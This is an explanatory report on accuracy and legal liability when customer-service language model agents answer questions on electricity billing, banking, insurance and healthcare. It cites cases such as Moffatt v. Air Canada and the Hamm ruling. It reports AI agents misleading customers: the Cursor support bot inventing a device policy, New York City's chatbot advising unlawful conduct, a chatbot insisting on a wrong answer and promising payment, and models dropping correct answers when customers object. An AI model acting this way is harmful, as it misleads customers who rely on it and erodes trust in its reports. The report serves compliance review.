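# Accuracy and compliance when general-purpose language models answer customers in electricity, finance and healthcare

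## How a customer-service language model works and which rules its answers must match

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what text comes next, which lets it write replies to questions. Electricity suppliers, banks, insurers and healthcare organisations use these models to answer customers. Many start with a general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which is trained for many uses rather than for one industry. They then build it into a service agent, the complete system that answers customers, which also includes instructions, documents, tools and a way for customers to reach staff.

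Electricity, finance and healthcare have detailed rules, and a fluent, polite answer can still get them wrong. Here, a misstatement means an answer that differs from the rule, policy, price or procedure in force for the customer, or that leaves out a condition that decides the case.

### One message through a service agent

Suppose a British household writes to its electricity supplier in December 2026 to ask whether it has to pay one of the charges on a new bill. The charge is for electricity the household used in April 2025, 20 months earlier.

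The supplier's software puts instructions in front of the customer's message and sends both to the model as one text. The instructions set the agent's role and tone, the subjects it may deal with and the cases it must pass to staff. They make some replies much more likely than others, but they do not guarantee that the model will follow them.

The next step is retrieval. The software searches the knowledge base, the documents the agent is meant to answer from, and gives the model the passages that seem relevant. In this case, they should include the supplier's guidance on old bills. If the search returns a page about late payment instead, the model starts with the wrong material.

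The agent also needs the household's records, which the model cannot reach by itself, so developers connect the model to tools. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as a request for every bill on the account since April 2025. Ordinary software then confirms the customer's identity, runs the request and returns the result. *Exploring the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models* (Majumder, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the same arrangement for power engineers, whose models can pass difficult calculations to specialist programs.

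The model then generates its reply piece by piece, choosing each piece according to its probability given everything before it, so the same question can get different answers on different occasions. Majumder and colleagues also found that small changes in the wording of a request changed the answers of the GPT models they tried. At this point the operator wants a grounded answer, one whose claims are all supported by the documents or account data supplied to the model. A grounded answer can still be wrong if it faithfully repeats an outdated document.

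Other software can check the draft before the customer sees it. Some checks are fixed rules, such as blocking any amount of money that is not in the account data. Others use a model judge, a language model that scores another model's answers, for instance on whether the retrieved passages support each claim. A judge given only those passages cannot detect that one of them is out of date.

The last component is handover, which passes the conversation to a member of staff. It matters when a check fails, when the customer asks for a person, or when the answer depends on a judgement the firm would not leave to software, such as whether a household deliberately blocked access to its meter.

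Fine-tuning, which happens before any of this, trains an existing model further on examples from one domain. It changes the model itself, whereas retrieval changes only what the model receives with each question. A supplier can use both, and a later section compares them.

Older chatbots use a decision tree or a list of keywords to select from a limited set of preset replies, as the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) described in *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023). Somebody at the firm has approved every sentence the customer can receive. Such a chatbot can pick the wrong reply or have none that fits, and customers complained to the CFPB of "doom loops" in which they couldn't reach a person. Approved replies can also become outdated. *ElectriQ* (Wang and Peng, 2025), a test of language models on Chinese electricity-service enquiries, attributes part of the weakness of utilities'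 older chatbots to scattered knowledge bases that different teams update at different times. A language model handles unexpected questions far better, but nobody at the firm has read its reply before the customer receives it.

### Must the household pay?

Suppliers face this question often. Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, reviewed seven large suppliers in its *Domestic Billing Performance Assessment* (2026) and reported that they had written off over £172 million in charges for almost 1 million customers under the back-billing rules. What the agent should tell this customer depends on four layers.

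**The law or licence condition.** Ofgem's *What to do if you get a back bill* gives the basic rule, under which households do not have to pay for energy used more than 12 months ago if the supplier had not billed them accurately for it, had not told them what they owed through a statement of account, or had set their direct debit too low. The protection does not cover customers who have "acted unreasonably". Ofgem's examples are blocking access to the meter, ignoring requests for payment and stealing energy.

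The binding text is condition 21BA of the supply licence. Ofgem's *Expectations for energy suppliers* (2020), an open letter to all licensed suppliers, reprints it with notes on its purpose. A supplier may charge only for units that the customer could reasonably be considered to have used in the 12 months before the supplier issued the bill or otherwise sought the money. The same limit covers standing charges. It has four exceptions:

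- the supplier sought the money before the condition took effect on 1 May 2018;
- the supplier has already billed the same units within the limit, and is still chasing payment;
- the customer's obstructive or manifestly unreasonable behaviour prevented a correct bill;
- Ofgem has, after consultation, published a statement adding some other circumstance.

The notes matter as much as the wording. A customer who ignores requests for a meter reading or fails to notice a run of estimated bills keeps the protection. Ignoring requests for *payment*, however, is on the consumer page's list of unreasonable conduct, so two similar phrases lead to opposite answers. The consumer page could also leave the impression that a statement of account always ends the protection, but in the 2020 letter Ofgem listed, among likely wrongful refusals, cases where monthly statements showed that a direct debit was too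 low and the supplier left the customer to notice.

So the household probably does not have to pay for April 2025, but answering only "no" would mislead it, because it can still be charged for later months. If the bill is dated 1 December 2026 and covers 20 months, the supplier must drop the charges for April to November 2025 and can bill for the 12 months since. If the bill is £1,250, spread evenly over the period, the household still owes £750.

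**Company policy.** The condition requires every contract to reflect the limit and forbids suppliers to enforce a term that conflicts with it. A supplier can still set its own policy on what evidence of obstruction it accepts, who approves an exception and how a customer may spread the £750. Ofgem told the House of Commons Energy Security and Net Zero Committee that it had found no systemic failure in how suppliers apply the rule, but had decided that they need more guidance to handle exceptions consistently (*Tackling the energy cost crisis*, 2026). Because the condition overrides company policy, an agent that follows its firm's policy exactly can still be wrong. Consumer bodies had earlier reported that some suppliers believed the limit did not cover prepayment meters, and an agent relying on a knowledge base written by one of those suppliers would have repeated the mistake to customers.

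The household also needs to know what to do next. It should contact the supplier, which must refund money it took in error, and it can complain if the supplier keeps asking for payment. If that fails, it can go to the Energy Ombudsman, the independent body that settles such disputes. The wait before it could do so was eight weeks when the UK government's *Fairer, faster redress in the energy market* (2026) appeared in June. The government announced a cut to six weeks, to take effect "as soon as reasonably possible" and no later than the day its Energy Independence Bill becomes law. An agent must give the waiting period that applies on the day of the conversation, but the announcement doesn't give an exact date for the change.

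**The customer's own account.** The first three layers give an answer only once somebody has checked the customer's record. For back bills, the 12-month limit runs back from the date of the bill, not the date of the household's question, and an earlier bill for the same units can reverse the result. The Energy Ombudsman's *What is back billing?* states this exception, ruling out back bills beyond 12 months "unless you've been billed for the same amount previously".

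| What the account shows | Must the household pay for April 2025? |
|---|---|
| First bill for those units issued in December 2026 | No |
| Correct bill for the same units issued in January 2026 and never paid | Yes, because they were nine months old when first billed |
| As in the first row, and the household never answered requests for meter readings | No |
| As in the first row, but the household had blocked access to the meter, which prevented a correct bill | Probably yes, once staff have examined the evidence |
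| As in the first row, but the customer is a microbusiness | No, the same limit applies |

The fourth row is the hardest for an agent to resolve because of suppliers' records rather than the model. Ofgem found weaknesses in the way many suppliers record their use of exceptions, so the account lookup may return nothing usable. Handing these cases over is therefore sensible.

### Why general training does not supply the answer

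A general-purpose model's training data may well include licence condition 21BA, but it also includes the rule's predecessors. According to Ofgem's *Energy Back-billing project*, suppliers voluntarily committed in 2007 not to bill for energy used more than 12 months earlier if the supplier was at fault. The licence condition does not depend on the supplier being at fault, but the price comparison site Uswitch still gives the 2007 wording on its back-billing page as the principle suppliers must follow. Only the 2007 wording suggests that a household whose meter failed through nobody's fault should pay for energy used more than 12 months earlier.

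Proposals add to the confusion. The Energy Security and Net Zero Committee recommended a six-month limit for customers with smart meters. Ofgem did not adopt it, but promised to review whether the billing rules need changing. It then announced in *Consumer Outcomes* (2026) that it plans to change those rules from the start of 2027. The public web describes the old principle, the present condition, the rejected limit and the planned reform in similar words. The correct answer depends on place as well as date, because Ofgem's licence conditions cover Great Britain but not Northern Ireland or other countries whose customers ask the same question in English.

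Models mostly cannot learn the other two layers through training. Developers can train models only on public data and data they have licensed, as Majumder and colleagues point out, which excludes a supplier's internal guidance on exceptions and this household's bills. Web search can bring a public rule up to date, but it cannot find a private policy.

The household did not say whether it had an earlier bill for April 2025, and the answer depends on that. A good adviser would look it up or ask, but a model can produce a complete and confident reply without the missing fact, because nothing in the way it generates text requires it. Majumder and colleagues noted that the models of 2024 generally attached no estimate of uncertainty to their output. Newer models are far more capable, and operators have to measure how often their particular agent guesses when it should ask. In Wang and Peng's scoring,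 human raters give credit for a clarifying question, or a referral to staff, when the information is insufficient.

### Three kinds of test

Published error rates come from three quite different exercises, and a rate from one does not carry over to another.

**Testing a firm's deployed agent** means putting questions to the system customers use, or reviewing a sample of its real conversations. Only these tests cover all four layers at once. They can expose an outdated page in the knowledge base, a lookup that returns the wrong bill, or a handover that fails. The results hold only for the version, date and mix of questions tested, so a supplier needs to test again if it changes its model or its regulator changes the rule. Outsiders can run only part of such a test, because without a customer account they can ask about back-billing in general but not about a particular bill.

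**Tests of models in a simulated service desk** replace the firm with an invented or reconstructed one. Researchers supply the rules, the customer enquiries and sometimes a mock database. Because they know the right answer to every case, they can compare models on equal terms. *ElectriQ* is closest to this kind, although the models in it work from an enquiry and some anonymised context, such as the customer's region, rather than a live account. For its Statutory Citation Correctness score (SCC), Wang and Peng give up to 100 points: 70 for matching the required facts in the current rule, 20 for the right region, version and period of validity, and 10 for citing the source. The score covers the public rule and much of the procedure. A high score is a reason to shortlist a model, but it doesn't show that a supplier has connected the model to the right documents.

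In **tests of public chatbots**, testers question products such as ChatGPT or Gemini as a member of the public would, without supplying the firm's documents or the customer's records. These tests are useful for judging what people may already believe when they contact their supplier. They can underestimate or overestimate how well the supplier's own agent performs. The agent may do much better because it has the current policy and the customer's account, or worse because its knowledge base still holds the 2007 wording while the public chatbot has found Ofgem's page.

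## Who is responsible for a wrong answer

When an automated service agent misinforms a customer, the firm that runs it is usually held responsible. A Canadian tribunal and a German court reached that result by treating the chatbot's words as the firm's own. Regulators in finance and electricity likewise hold firms to the same duties they had before they automated their replies. A Chinese court reached the opposite result in a case about a general-purpose chatbot. Courts have rarely ruled on how far an on-screen warning protects a firm.

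### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case from British Columbia. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied for the reduced rate on 17 November. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides never agreed on a refund.

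Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal ground. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, treated it as a claim for negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was a service provider dealing with a consumer.
- The chatbot's statement was untrue, since the policy page contradicted it.
- Air Canada was negligent, because it had not taken reasonable care to make sure that the chatbot was accurate.
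- Moffatt reasonably relied on the answer, having no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.
- The reliance caused a loss, because Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at the full fare.

Rivers set damages at C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the tickets would have cost at a bereavement fare of about $380 each way plus taxes and charges. With interest and tribunal fees, the airline had to pay C$812.02. (The fares and taxes listed in the decision actually give a difference of $670.88, so two slips in the addition cost Moffatt $20.)

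Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it appeared on a fixed page or in a chat window.

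The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on the site. The argument failed because Air Canada did not explain why a customer should trust the policy page more than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. Many service agents now attach a source link to each answer. On Rivers's reasoning, a company is still responsible for a false answer that includes such a link.

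The decision is well known but does not bind any court. No lawyer argued for either side, and an employee represented the airline. It is unclear whether the chatbot used a language model. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations* quotes an airline spokesperson as saying that the company developed it before generative AI became available.

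Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, regrets that the decision includes so little explanation of negligence. He thinks Air Canada could have described how it trained and tested the chatbot, and argued that the wrong answer was not the result of carelessness. A firm whose agent uses a language model could try that defence, but it would need records of what it tested before launch and what it did about the errors it found.

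Claimants must also prove a loss, which limits such claims. The household with the £1,250 back bill owes only £750 of it. If the supplier's agent wrongly tells the household that it owes nothing, it can't claim £750 under the tribunal's test, because it owed that money anyway. It would have to show that it acted differently because of the answer, as Moffatt did by flying. If the agent instead demands the full £1,250 and the household pays, it loses £500, which the supplier must refund under the back-billing rule whether or not anyone was negligent.

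### Rulings since Moffatt

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, decided the closest later case on 12 May 2026. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW had sued Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company whose two managing directors practise there as doctors. In April 2025 the company's AI chatbot told an enquirer that both men were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. When asked which specialist title they held, it gave a different one, and it gave a third in answer to a further question. Neither man had completed specialist training, and two of the three titles do not exist.

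Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so no human decision was behind its answers. It added that an outside contractor had built the chatbot using only texts from the company's website, none of which contained the false titles. The court rejected these arguments and treated the chatbot as a technical means that the company used to communicate with patients and sufficiently controlled. As proof of control, it noted that after the complaint the company had an instruction and a keyword filter added, and the false answers stopped.

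The judges reached the same conclusion as Rivers by different reasoning, drawing on an earlier German ruling about software that assembles contracts from a user's answers. They also read German law in line with the EU directive on unfair commercial practices, so courts in other member states could reason similarly.

Hamm goes further than *Moffatt* in two respects. The association did not have to find a patient who had relied on the answer and lost money, because German unfair-competition law allows it to seek an order against a misleading statement as such. It also did not have to prove carelessness. The court said that Aesthetify would have lost even on a test of care, because patients choosing a cosmetic doctor obviously want to know about qualifications, the company advertised the specialist titles of other doctors it employed, and healthcare calls for especially strict standards. A careful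 operator would have foreseen the question and made sure before launch that the chatbot answered it correctly.

Aesthetify, which had declined to pay €260 in warning costs, now faces a penalty of up to €250,000 for each repetition. The ruling isn't final. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) reported in June that the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. The judges did not decide whether a firm is responsible for a false reply that a user provokes with a leading question.

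In January 2026, by contrast, the Hangzhou Internet Court in China dismissed a user's claim against the developer of a general AI app. Asked about university admissions, the app had given a wrong campus address, insisted it was correct, and promised to pay ¥100,000 if it was wrong. The lawyer Ivy Liang explains in an article for the law firm Gowling WLG that Chinese courts class generative AI as a service, not a product, so a provider is liable for an error only if it was at fault. So far, providers have won such cases where they could show clear warnings and reasonable technical safeguards, such as retrieval.

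None of the three decisions treats the software as a legal person. In Canada and Germany this meant that the software's words counted as the firm's own, but in Hangzhou it meant that the software's promise bound nobody. The facts explain at least part of the difference. The developer of a general app cannot know the address of every campus, whereas an airline knows its own refund policy and a clinic knows its own doctors' qualifications. An electricity supplier whose agent misquotes its own tariff is in the same position as the airline, but no Chinese court has yet said so.

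Two further German rulings concern defamation by AI systems. A Hamburg court held the operator of the Grok chatbot liable for a false claim that an association received government money, according to the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026). In June 2026 a Munich court treated false statements in Google's AI search summaries as Google's own, according to Heaton's *You can't blame the AI* (2026). Both rulings support the view that an operator is responsible for what its system writes, but neither deals with a paying customer who relied on a wrong answer.

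The United States had no comparable decision by June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). But California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, stops a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still contest causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else shared the fault.

Some firms pay for a chatbot's mistake without a ruling. In 2026 a BMW dealership in Toronto withdrew its chatbot's offer of C$27,162.79 for a customer's car, then honoured it after a call from CBC News. According to The Drive, the chatbot had mistaken the amount the customer still owed on the car for the amount the dealership was willing to pay. The case suggests that publicity can lead a firm to pay, but it doesn't show whether the law would have required the dealership to do so.

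A firm that is responsible to a customer for a wrong answer can try to recover its loss from the company that supplied the model or built the agent. Lawyers interviewed by National Magazine expect that the supplier may then argue that the firm gave the system poor documents or tested it badly. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons expect courts to look first to the business that deployed the tool, but they expect more difficulty when another company developed it. The firm's contract with the supplier therefore matters for recovering the loss, but the customer does not need to read it.

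### Finance

Banks, brokers and insurers have duties that apply even if no customer sues. The CFPB's 2023 report is still the fullest official account of how a US bank's chatbot can breach them. The CFPB warned that a bank may break the law if its chatbot misstates information that the law requires to be accurate. It also described a less visible failure, in which a customer invokes a federal right and the chatbot does not detect this.

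Suppose a customer types, "That $180 card payment on Tuesday wasn't me." Under Regulation E, the US rule on electronic payments, this can count as notice of an error even if the customer doesn't use the word "dispute" or mention the regulation. The bank normally has 10 business days to investigate, or up to 45 days if it provisionally credits the account. An agent that replies with the merchant's name and the time of the payment has said nothing false, but it has only repeated the record the customer is disputing. If it doesn't open a case, the bank may miss its deadline.

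The CFPB was worried mainly about chatbots that recognise a dispute only from particular words. A language model may instead fail at the next step, by promising to open a dispute without starting the bank's formal process. One customer told the CFPB that a bank's chat service had twice promised to open a dispute, but that none had appeared on the account.

The CFPB's chatbot report never had legal force of its own. The CFPB stated in a note that the report imposed no obligations and interpreted no law, and it now labels the accompanying press release as archived content that may be outdated. In May 2025 the CFPB also withdrew 67 guidance documents. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* lists the 28 that were policy statements, interpretive rules or advisory opinions, and the chatbot report is not one of them. The other 39 include a circular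 on explaining credit decisions made with complex algorithms. These withdrawals do little to help a bank when a customer disputes a payment, because the statutes and regulations remain in force and, as America's Credit Unions itself warns its members, states and individuals can still sue.

Enforcement by the bureau is less certain than it was. Berry (2026), in *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*, reported that a judge had put mass layoffs on hold until the Senate confirms a permanent director. According to Berry's *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* (2026), a federal judge in September became the third to rule that the administration's 2025 attempt to halt the bureau's funding was unlawful and unconstitutional. For a compliance officer, the 2023 report is a good list of what can go wrong, but the regulations set out what the bank must do.

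US brokerage firms also answer to FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body. Its Rule 2210 prohibits firms from making false or misleading statements to the public, or omitting a material fact if that would make a communication misleading. In its annual oversight report of December 2025, FINRA reminded firms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to other technology. One risk it listed was that a model could misinterpret rules or policies and present the result as fact.

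In the United Kingdom, the main obligation is the Consumer Duty of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers information they can understand when they need it, and provide support that does not obstruct them. An insurer's agent can breach the duty without stating anything false, for example by confirming that a policy covers water damage but leaving out the exclusion for gradual leaks. Customers cannot sue for a breach of the Consumer Duty itself, but they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides what is fair in each case.

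The FCA has chosen to apply these existing rules to AI rather than write new ones. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised that approach as "wait and see" and asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer-protection rules apply to AI and which senior managers are accountable when it causes harm. The dispute is about how clearly firms can tell in advance what the regulator expects. Neither side suggests that automating its answers exempts a bank from the Consumer Duty.

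### Electricity

Condition 0 of the domestic supply licence, the Standards of Conduct, requires British suppliers to give customers information that is complete, accurate and not misleading. It applies to what a supplier omits as well as what it states. An agent's answer may therefore fall short if it correctly tells the household not to pay for April 2025 but leaves out the £750 the household still owes. Ofgem can fine a supplier up to 10% of its turnover for breaching the licence.

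In May 2025, Ofgem also published guidance on the ethical use of AI in the energy sector. It sets out good practice on governance, risk and staff competence, but adds no binding obligations. A supplier that follows it will have evidence of good practice to show an investigator, but the guidance provides no defence for an inaccurate answer.

The EU's 2019 Electricity Directive gives customers a right to a good standard of service and complaint handling from their supplier, and requires bills and billing information to be accurate and clear. It has no special rule for automated replies. National regulators apply the directive through national law.

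### Healthcare

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, is one of the few laws written for messages that generative AI sends to patients. Health facilities, clinics and doctors' practices that use generative AI to write a message about a patient's clinical information must state that AI generated it and explain how the patient can reach a human. In an online chat, the notice must stay visible throughout. These requirements do not apply if a licensed or certified healthcare provider has read and reviewed the message.

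The law exempts administrative matters, and names appointment scheduling and billing as examples. Much of a hospital service desk's work is therefore exempt. A reply that moves an appointment needs no notice, but one that explains a blood result does. Since one conversation can include both, a clinic may find it simpler to show the notice all the time than to have software detect when it is required.

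AB 3030 also does not require the message to be correct. A clinic that labels its chatbot properly but tells a patient to prepare for a scan the wrong way has complied with this law, though it would still have to answer for the error under the ordinary rules on negligence and professional conduct. The law does not cover health insurers, so insurance and consumer law apply to a wrong answer about what a plan pays for.

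### What the EU AI Act requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act has required providers of AI systems to ensure that people are told when they are communicating with one, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably attentive person. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) lists this duty among the rules that chatbot operators must observe. Providers include companies that have a system developed and put it into service under their own name. A bank that hires a contractor to build its assistant will therefore often be the provider, even though another company trained the underlying model.

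Fines for breaching the article can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Like AB 3030, however, the article regulates disclosure. For an ordinary customer chatbot, the duty to give correct answers still comes from consumer law, sector rules and the contract.

### Do disclaimers protect the firm?

Many chat windows warn that AI can make mistakes. The argument that this warning should help the firm starts from the rule that a customer who claims for negligent misrepresentation must have reasonably relied on the answer. Barry Sookman asked in National Magazine whether reliance can be reasonable when the customer knows that AI is unreliable. He also pointed out that firms commonly disclaim such errors in their terms of service, and that Air Canada does not appear to have relied on any website terms. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate hearing in 2023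 that users need to verify models' answers. The Hangzhou ruling gives the argument some judicial support, since clear warnings counted in the provider's favour.

Rivers, however, saw no reason why customers should have to double-check a firm's own website, and the Hamm court found no evidence for the claim that everyone knows to check a chatbot's answers. Google made a similar argument in Munich and lost. The Hamm judges thought that many people trust a computer's answer more because machines seem less prone to error than humans, and added that Aesthetify would hardly have installed a chatbot if it expected patients to distrust it. In Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (June 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that a firm should be as liable for an AI agent as for a human one, since it would otherwise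 gain by replacing careful staff with faulty software.

Neither *Moffatt* nor the Hamm case was decided on the basis of an explicit warning in the chat, so the effect of such a warning remains open. Section 50 of Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 suggests a possible answer. Under that section, what a trader tells a consumer about a service can become part of the contract if the consumer takes it into account when making a decision. The trader can qualify the statement on the same occasion, but cannot use a term elsewhere in the contract to exclude liability for it.

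A general warning is therefore weak protection when a firm answers questions about its own prices and policies. It might reduce damages in a private claim, but it doesn't release a bank from investigating an error or a supplier from the 12-month limit. A specific qualification protects the firm better. If the model answers, "You probably don't have to pay for April 2025, but I haven't checked whether we billed you for it before," the household knows which fact could change the result, so the answer is no longer a misstatement.

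| Duty | Typical breach by a service agent | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care that statements to customers are accurate (Canadian law, as applied in *Moffatt*) | Promising a refund that the firm's policy rules out | The customer, through a tribunal or court |
| No misleading commercial statements (German unfair-competition law) | Giving a doctor a specialist title that the doctor does not hold | Consumer associations and competitors, through the courts |
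| Timely investigation of payment errors (US Regulation E) | Explaining a disputed payment instead of opening a case | The CFPB and other banking regulators; customers can also sue |
| Fair communications that are not misleading (FINRA Rule 2210) | Describing an investment's return and omitting a material risk | FINRA |
| Good outcomes for retail customers (UK Consumer Duty) | Confirming insurance cover without the exclusion that decides the claim | The FCA; the Financial Ombudsman Service decides individual complaints |
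| Complete and accurate information, and the 12-month billing limit (British supply licence) | Telling a household to pay for energy used 20 months ago | Ofgem; the Energy Ombudsman decides individual complaints |
| AI notice and a route to a human in clinical messages (California AB 3030) | Explaining a test result with neither | California's medical boards and its public health department |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI (EU AI Act, Article 50(1)) | Presenting the agent as a member of staff | National market surveillance authorities |

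## The ways answers misstate rules, policies and procedures

Reviewers of a service agent's conversations need to know how an answer went wrong as well as whether it did, because the fix depends on the cause. Replacing an outdated page in the knowledge base, for example, does not correct a policy that the model made up. Auditors can use the nine kinds of misstatement below as a checklist, and one answer may fit several.

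### Invented policies

When a model has no information about the cause of a customer's problem, it may make up a plausible explanation. Support pages across the web describe device limits, waiting periods and security checks, so an invented rule of this kind sounds familiar. This happened publicly to Anysphere, the company behind the AI coding assistant Cursor.

In April 2025, Cursor users noticed that switching computers logged them out. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that some wrote to customer support and received an email from "Sam", an AI agent, which described the logouts as "expected behavior" under a new login policy. According to eWeek, one email presented "one device per subscription" as a core security feature, but Cursor had no such policy.

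The story spread on Reddit and Hacker News, and some users reported cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Anysphere, then wrote on Reddit that customers were free to use several machines and that an AI support bot had given an incorrect response. The company had recently changed how it secured login sessions. The logouts appear to have come from a race condition, a fault that depends on which of two operations finishes first. It created unwanted sessions on slow connections, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. Anysphere fixed the fault, refunded affected users and began labelling AI-written support replies.

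The customers were reporting a real bug, but the agent told them the problem was due to a rule. A firm whose agent does this may lose the customers it misinforms as well as the bug reports its engineers need.

A reviewer can spot an invented policy by searching the knowledge base for its key term, such as "one device", and finding no match. The answer often gives a reason for the rule, such as security, but no document or start date. Models also add invented conditions to real procedures. In tests by the Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, an answer from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model wrongly included a court order as a requirement for adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports this error and notes that following the advice would cause people needless expense and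 stress.

### Rules that were right once, or are right elsewhere

A model can state a rule that has since been replaced, as when an electricity agent quotes the 2007 back-billing principle from its training data. Retrieval can also cause this mistake, because a search that ranks passages by their similarity to the question may rank an old page above the current one. New York City's chatbot for business owners seems to have made this mistake, along with several others.

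The city launched the chatbot in October 2023. It ran on Microsoft's Azure AI services and was supposed to draw on more than 2,000 of the city's web pages for businesses. In March 2024 reporters tested it for The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (republished in 2026). Rosalind Black, a housing director at the legal aid organisation Legal Services NYC, then tried it and found the errors about lock-outs and rent listed in the table.

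| Subject | The chatbot's answer | The rule in New York City |
|---|---|---|
| Housing vouchers | Landlords need not accept tenants who use them | Landlords may not discriminate by source of income, except in some small buildings where they or their family live |
| Cash | A restaurant can refuse it | Businesses must accept cash, under a law passed in 2020 |
| Tips | An employer can take them | An employer cannot, although tips sometimes count towards the minimum wage |
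| Lock-outs | A landlord can lock out a tenant | A landlord cannot, once the tenant has lived there for 30 days |
| Rent | No limits apply | Limits apply to the city's many rent-stabilised homes |

The answer about cash would have been right before the 2020 law. The answer about vouchers was even more out of date. Quartz found on the city's own website that this discrimination had been illegal since 2008. It is unclear whether the chatbot's search missed the relevant pages or the model failed to use them.

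New York City's chatbot was still giving unlawful advice days after the investigation appeared. Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City's AI chatbot*, reported that it told the Associated Press an employer could dismiss a worker who complained of sexual harassment. It also said that a restaurant could serve cheese bitten by a rat if customers were informed. Mayor Eric Adams admitted that some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot online, arguing that developers improve new technology by letting users find its faults.

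New York City strengthened its chatbot's warnings, telling visitors not to use the responses as legal or professional advice. When reporters for The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it replied that they could. The warning was on the page around the chat, and nothing in the reply suggests that the model had been given it.

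The city later improved some answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would answer. The chatbot stayed online until early 2026, when a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

The incidents at Anysphere and the city advice service are useful to firms in electricity, finance and healthcare, even though they happened outside those sectors. Both agents had the same job as agents in those firms, which is to answer from an organisation's own rules, under its name, for people who have little reason to doubt them. A bank's agent can invent a reason for a blocked card just as Sam invented one for the logouts. The incidents don't show how often agents in those sectors would make errors,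 because the reporters chose questions to find mistakes, nobody counted Sam's correct emails, and both agents predate the models that firms can buy today.

Such an answer often gives no date or place. The reviewer should compare it with the rule in force where the customer lives, on the day of the conversation, and watch for the names of abolished schemes or replaced regulators. If the wording closely follows an old page in the knowledge base, the firm should remove that page before attributing the error to the model.

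### Missing exceptions and deadlines

Documents usually state the general rule first and the exceptions further down. Retrieval systems cut documents into passages, so the search may return the rule without its exceptions. Instructions to keep replies short make answers more likely to omit the exceptions. The chatbot vendor boost.ai gives an insurance example in *Orchestrating trust*, an article last updated in March 2026, in which an agent answers "Yes, you are covered" without saying that this applies only to customers with the Platinum Plan.

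A reviewer should suspect that a plain yes or no omits a condition when the source contains "unless", "only if", "except" or "within". Answers can also omit rights that the customer never mentions, as when a bank's agent explains a disputed payment without opening a case. To catch these omissions, the reviewer has to ask what a competent staff member would have raised unprompted.

### Wrong figures

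A model writes digits the same way as words, and it may assign a neighbouring number in a table almost the same probability as the right one. It can also copy a real number that belongs to something else, as the BMW dealership's chatbot did.

Suppose a household pays 27p per kilowatt-hour by day and 9p at night, and asks what it will cost to charge its car with 40 kilowatt-hours overnight. The correct answer is £3.60. An agent that uses the day rate will answer £10.80, which will look correct to anyone who checks only that the rate is on the tariff sheet and the multiplication is right. Before repeating the calculation, reviewers should therefore check that each figure comes from the right row, for the right date, of the customer's own tariff. They should take particular care with prices that lack a unit or a date.

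### Real citations for wrong claims

An agent may link to a relevant page and still make a claim the page does not support, as the chatbot in *Moffatt* did.

An answer can cite a real source that doesn't support its claim. Software that checks only whether the link works or the document exists will miss this, so a reviewer has to open the source and find the sentence that supports the claim. Typically, the page covers the general subject but not the particular amount, deadline or type of customer in the answer. New York's site advised users to verify answers through the links provided, but The Markup found that the chatbot often gave none.

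### Steps in the wrong order

A search may return the parts of a procedure in order of relevance to the question, and the model may then present them in that order. The model may also use the order that is usual at other organisations.

An answer can give the real steps of a procedure in the wrong order. Suppose a health insurer pays for scans only if it has approved them in advance, but its agent tells a patient to book the scan, attend the appointment, and then send in the approval form with the invoice. The patient may then have to pay for the scan. A reviewer can catch this error by following the steps in the order given and checking whether the patient would already have what each one requires. Another warning sign is that the answer leaves out words such as "before" and "once you have" that appear in the source.

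### Answers that change

Two customers who ask the same question can get opposite answers because of randomness in the model's replies. Wording a question differently can also retrieve different passages, and a model may abandon a correct answer when a customer objects to it. Aesthetify's chatbot changed the doctors' titles within a single conversation.

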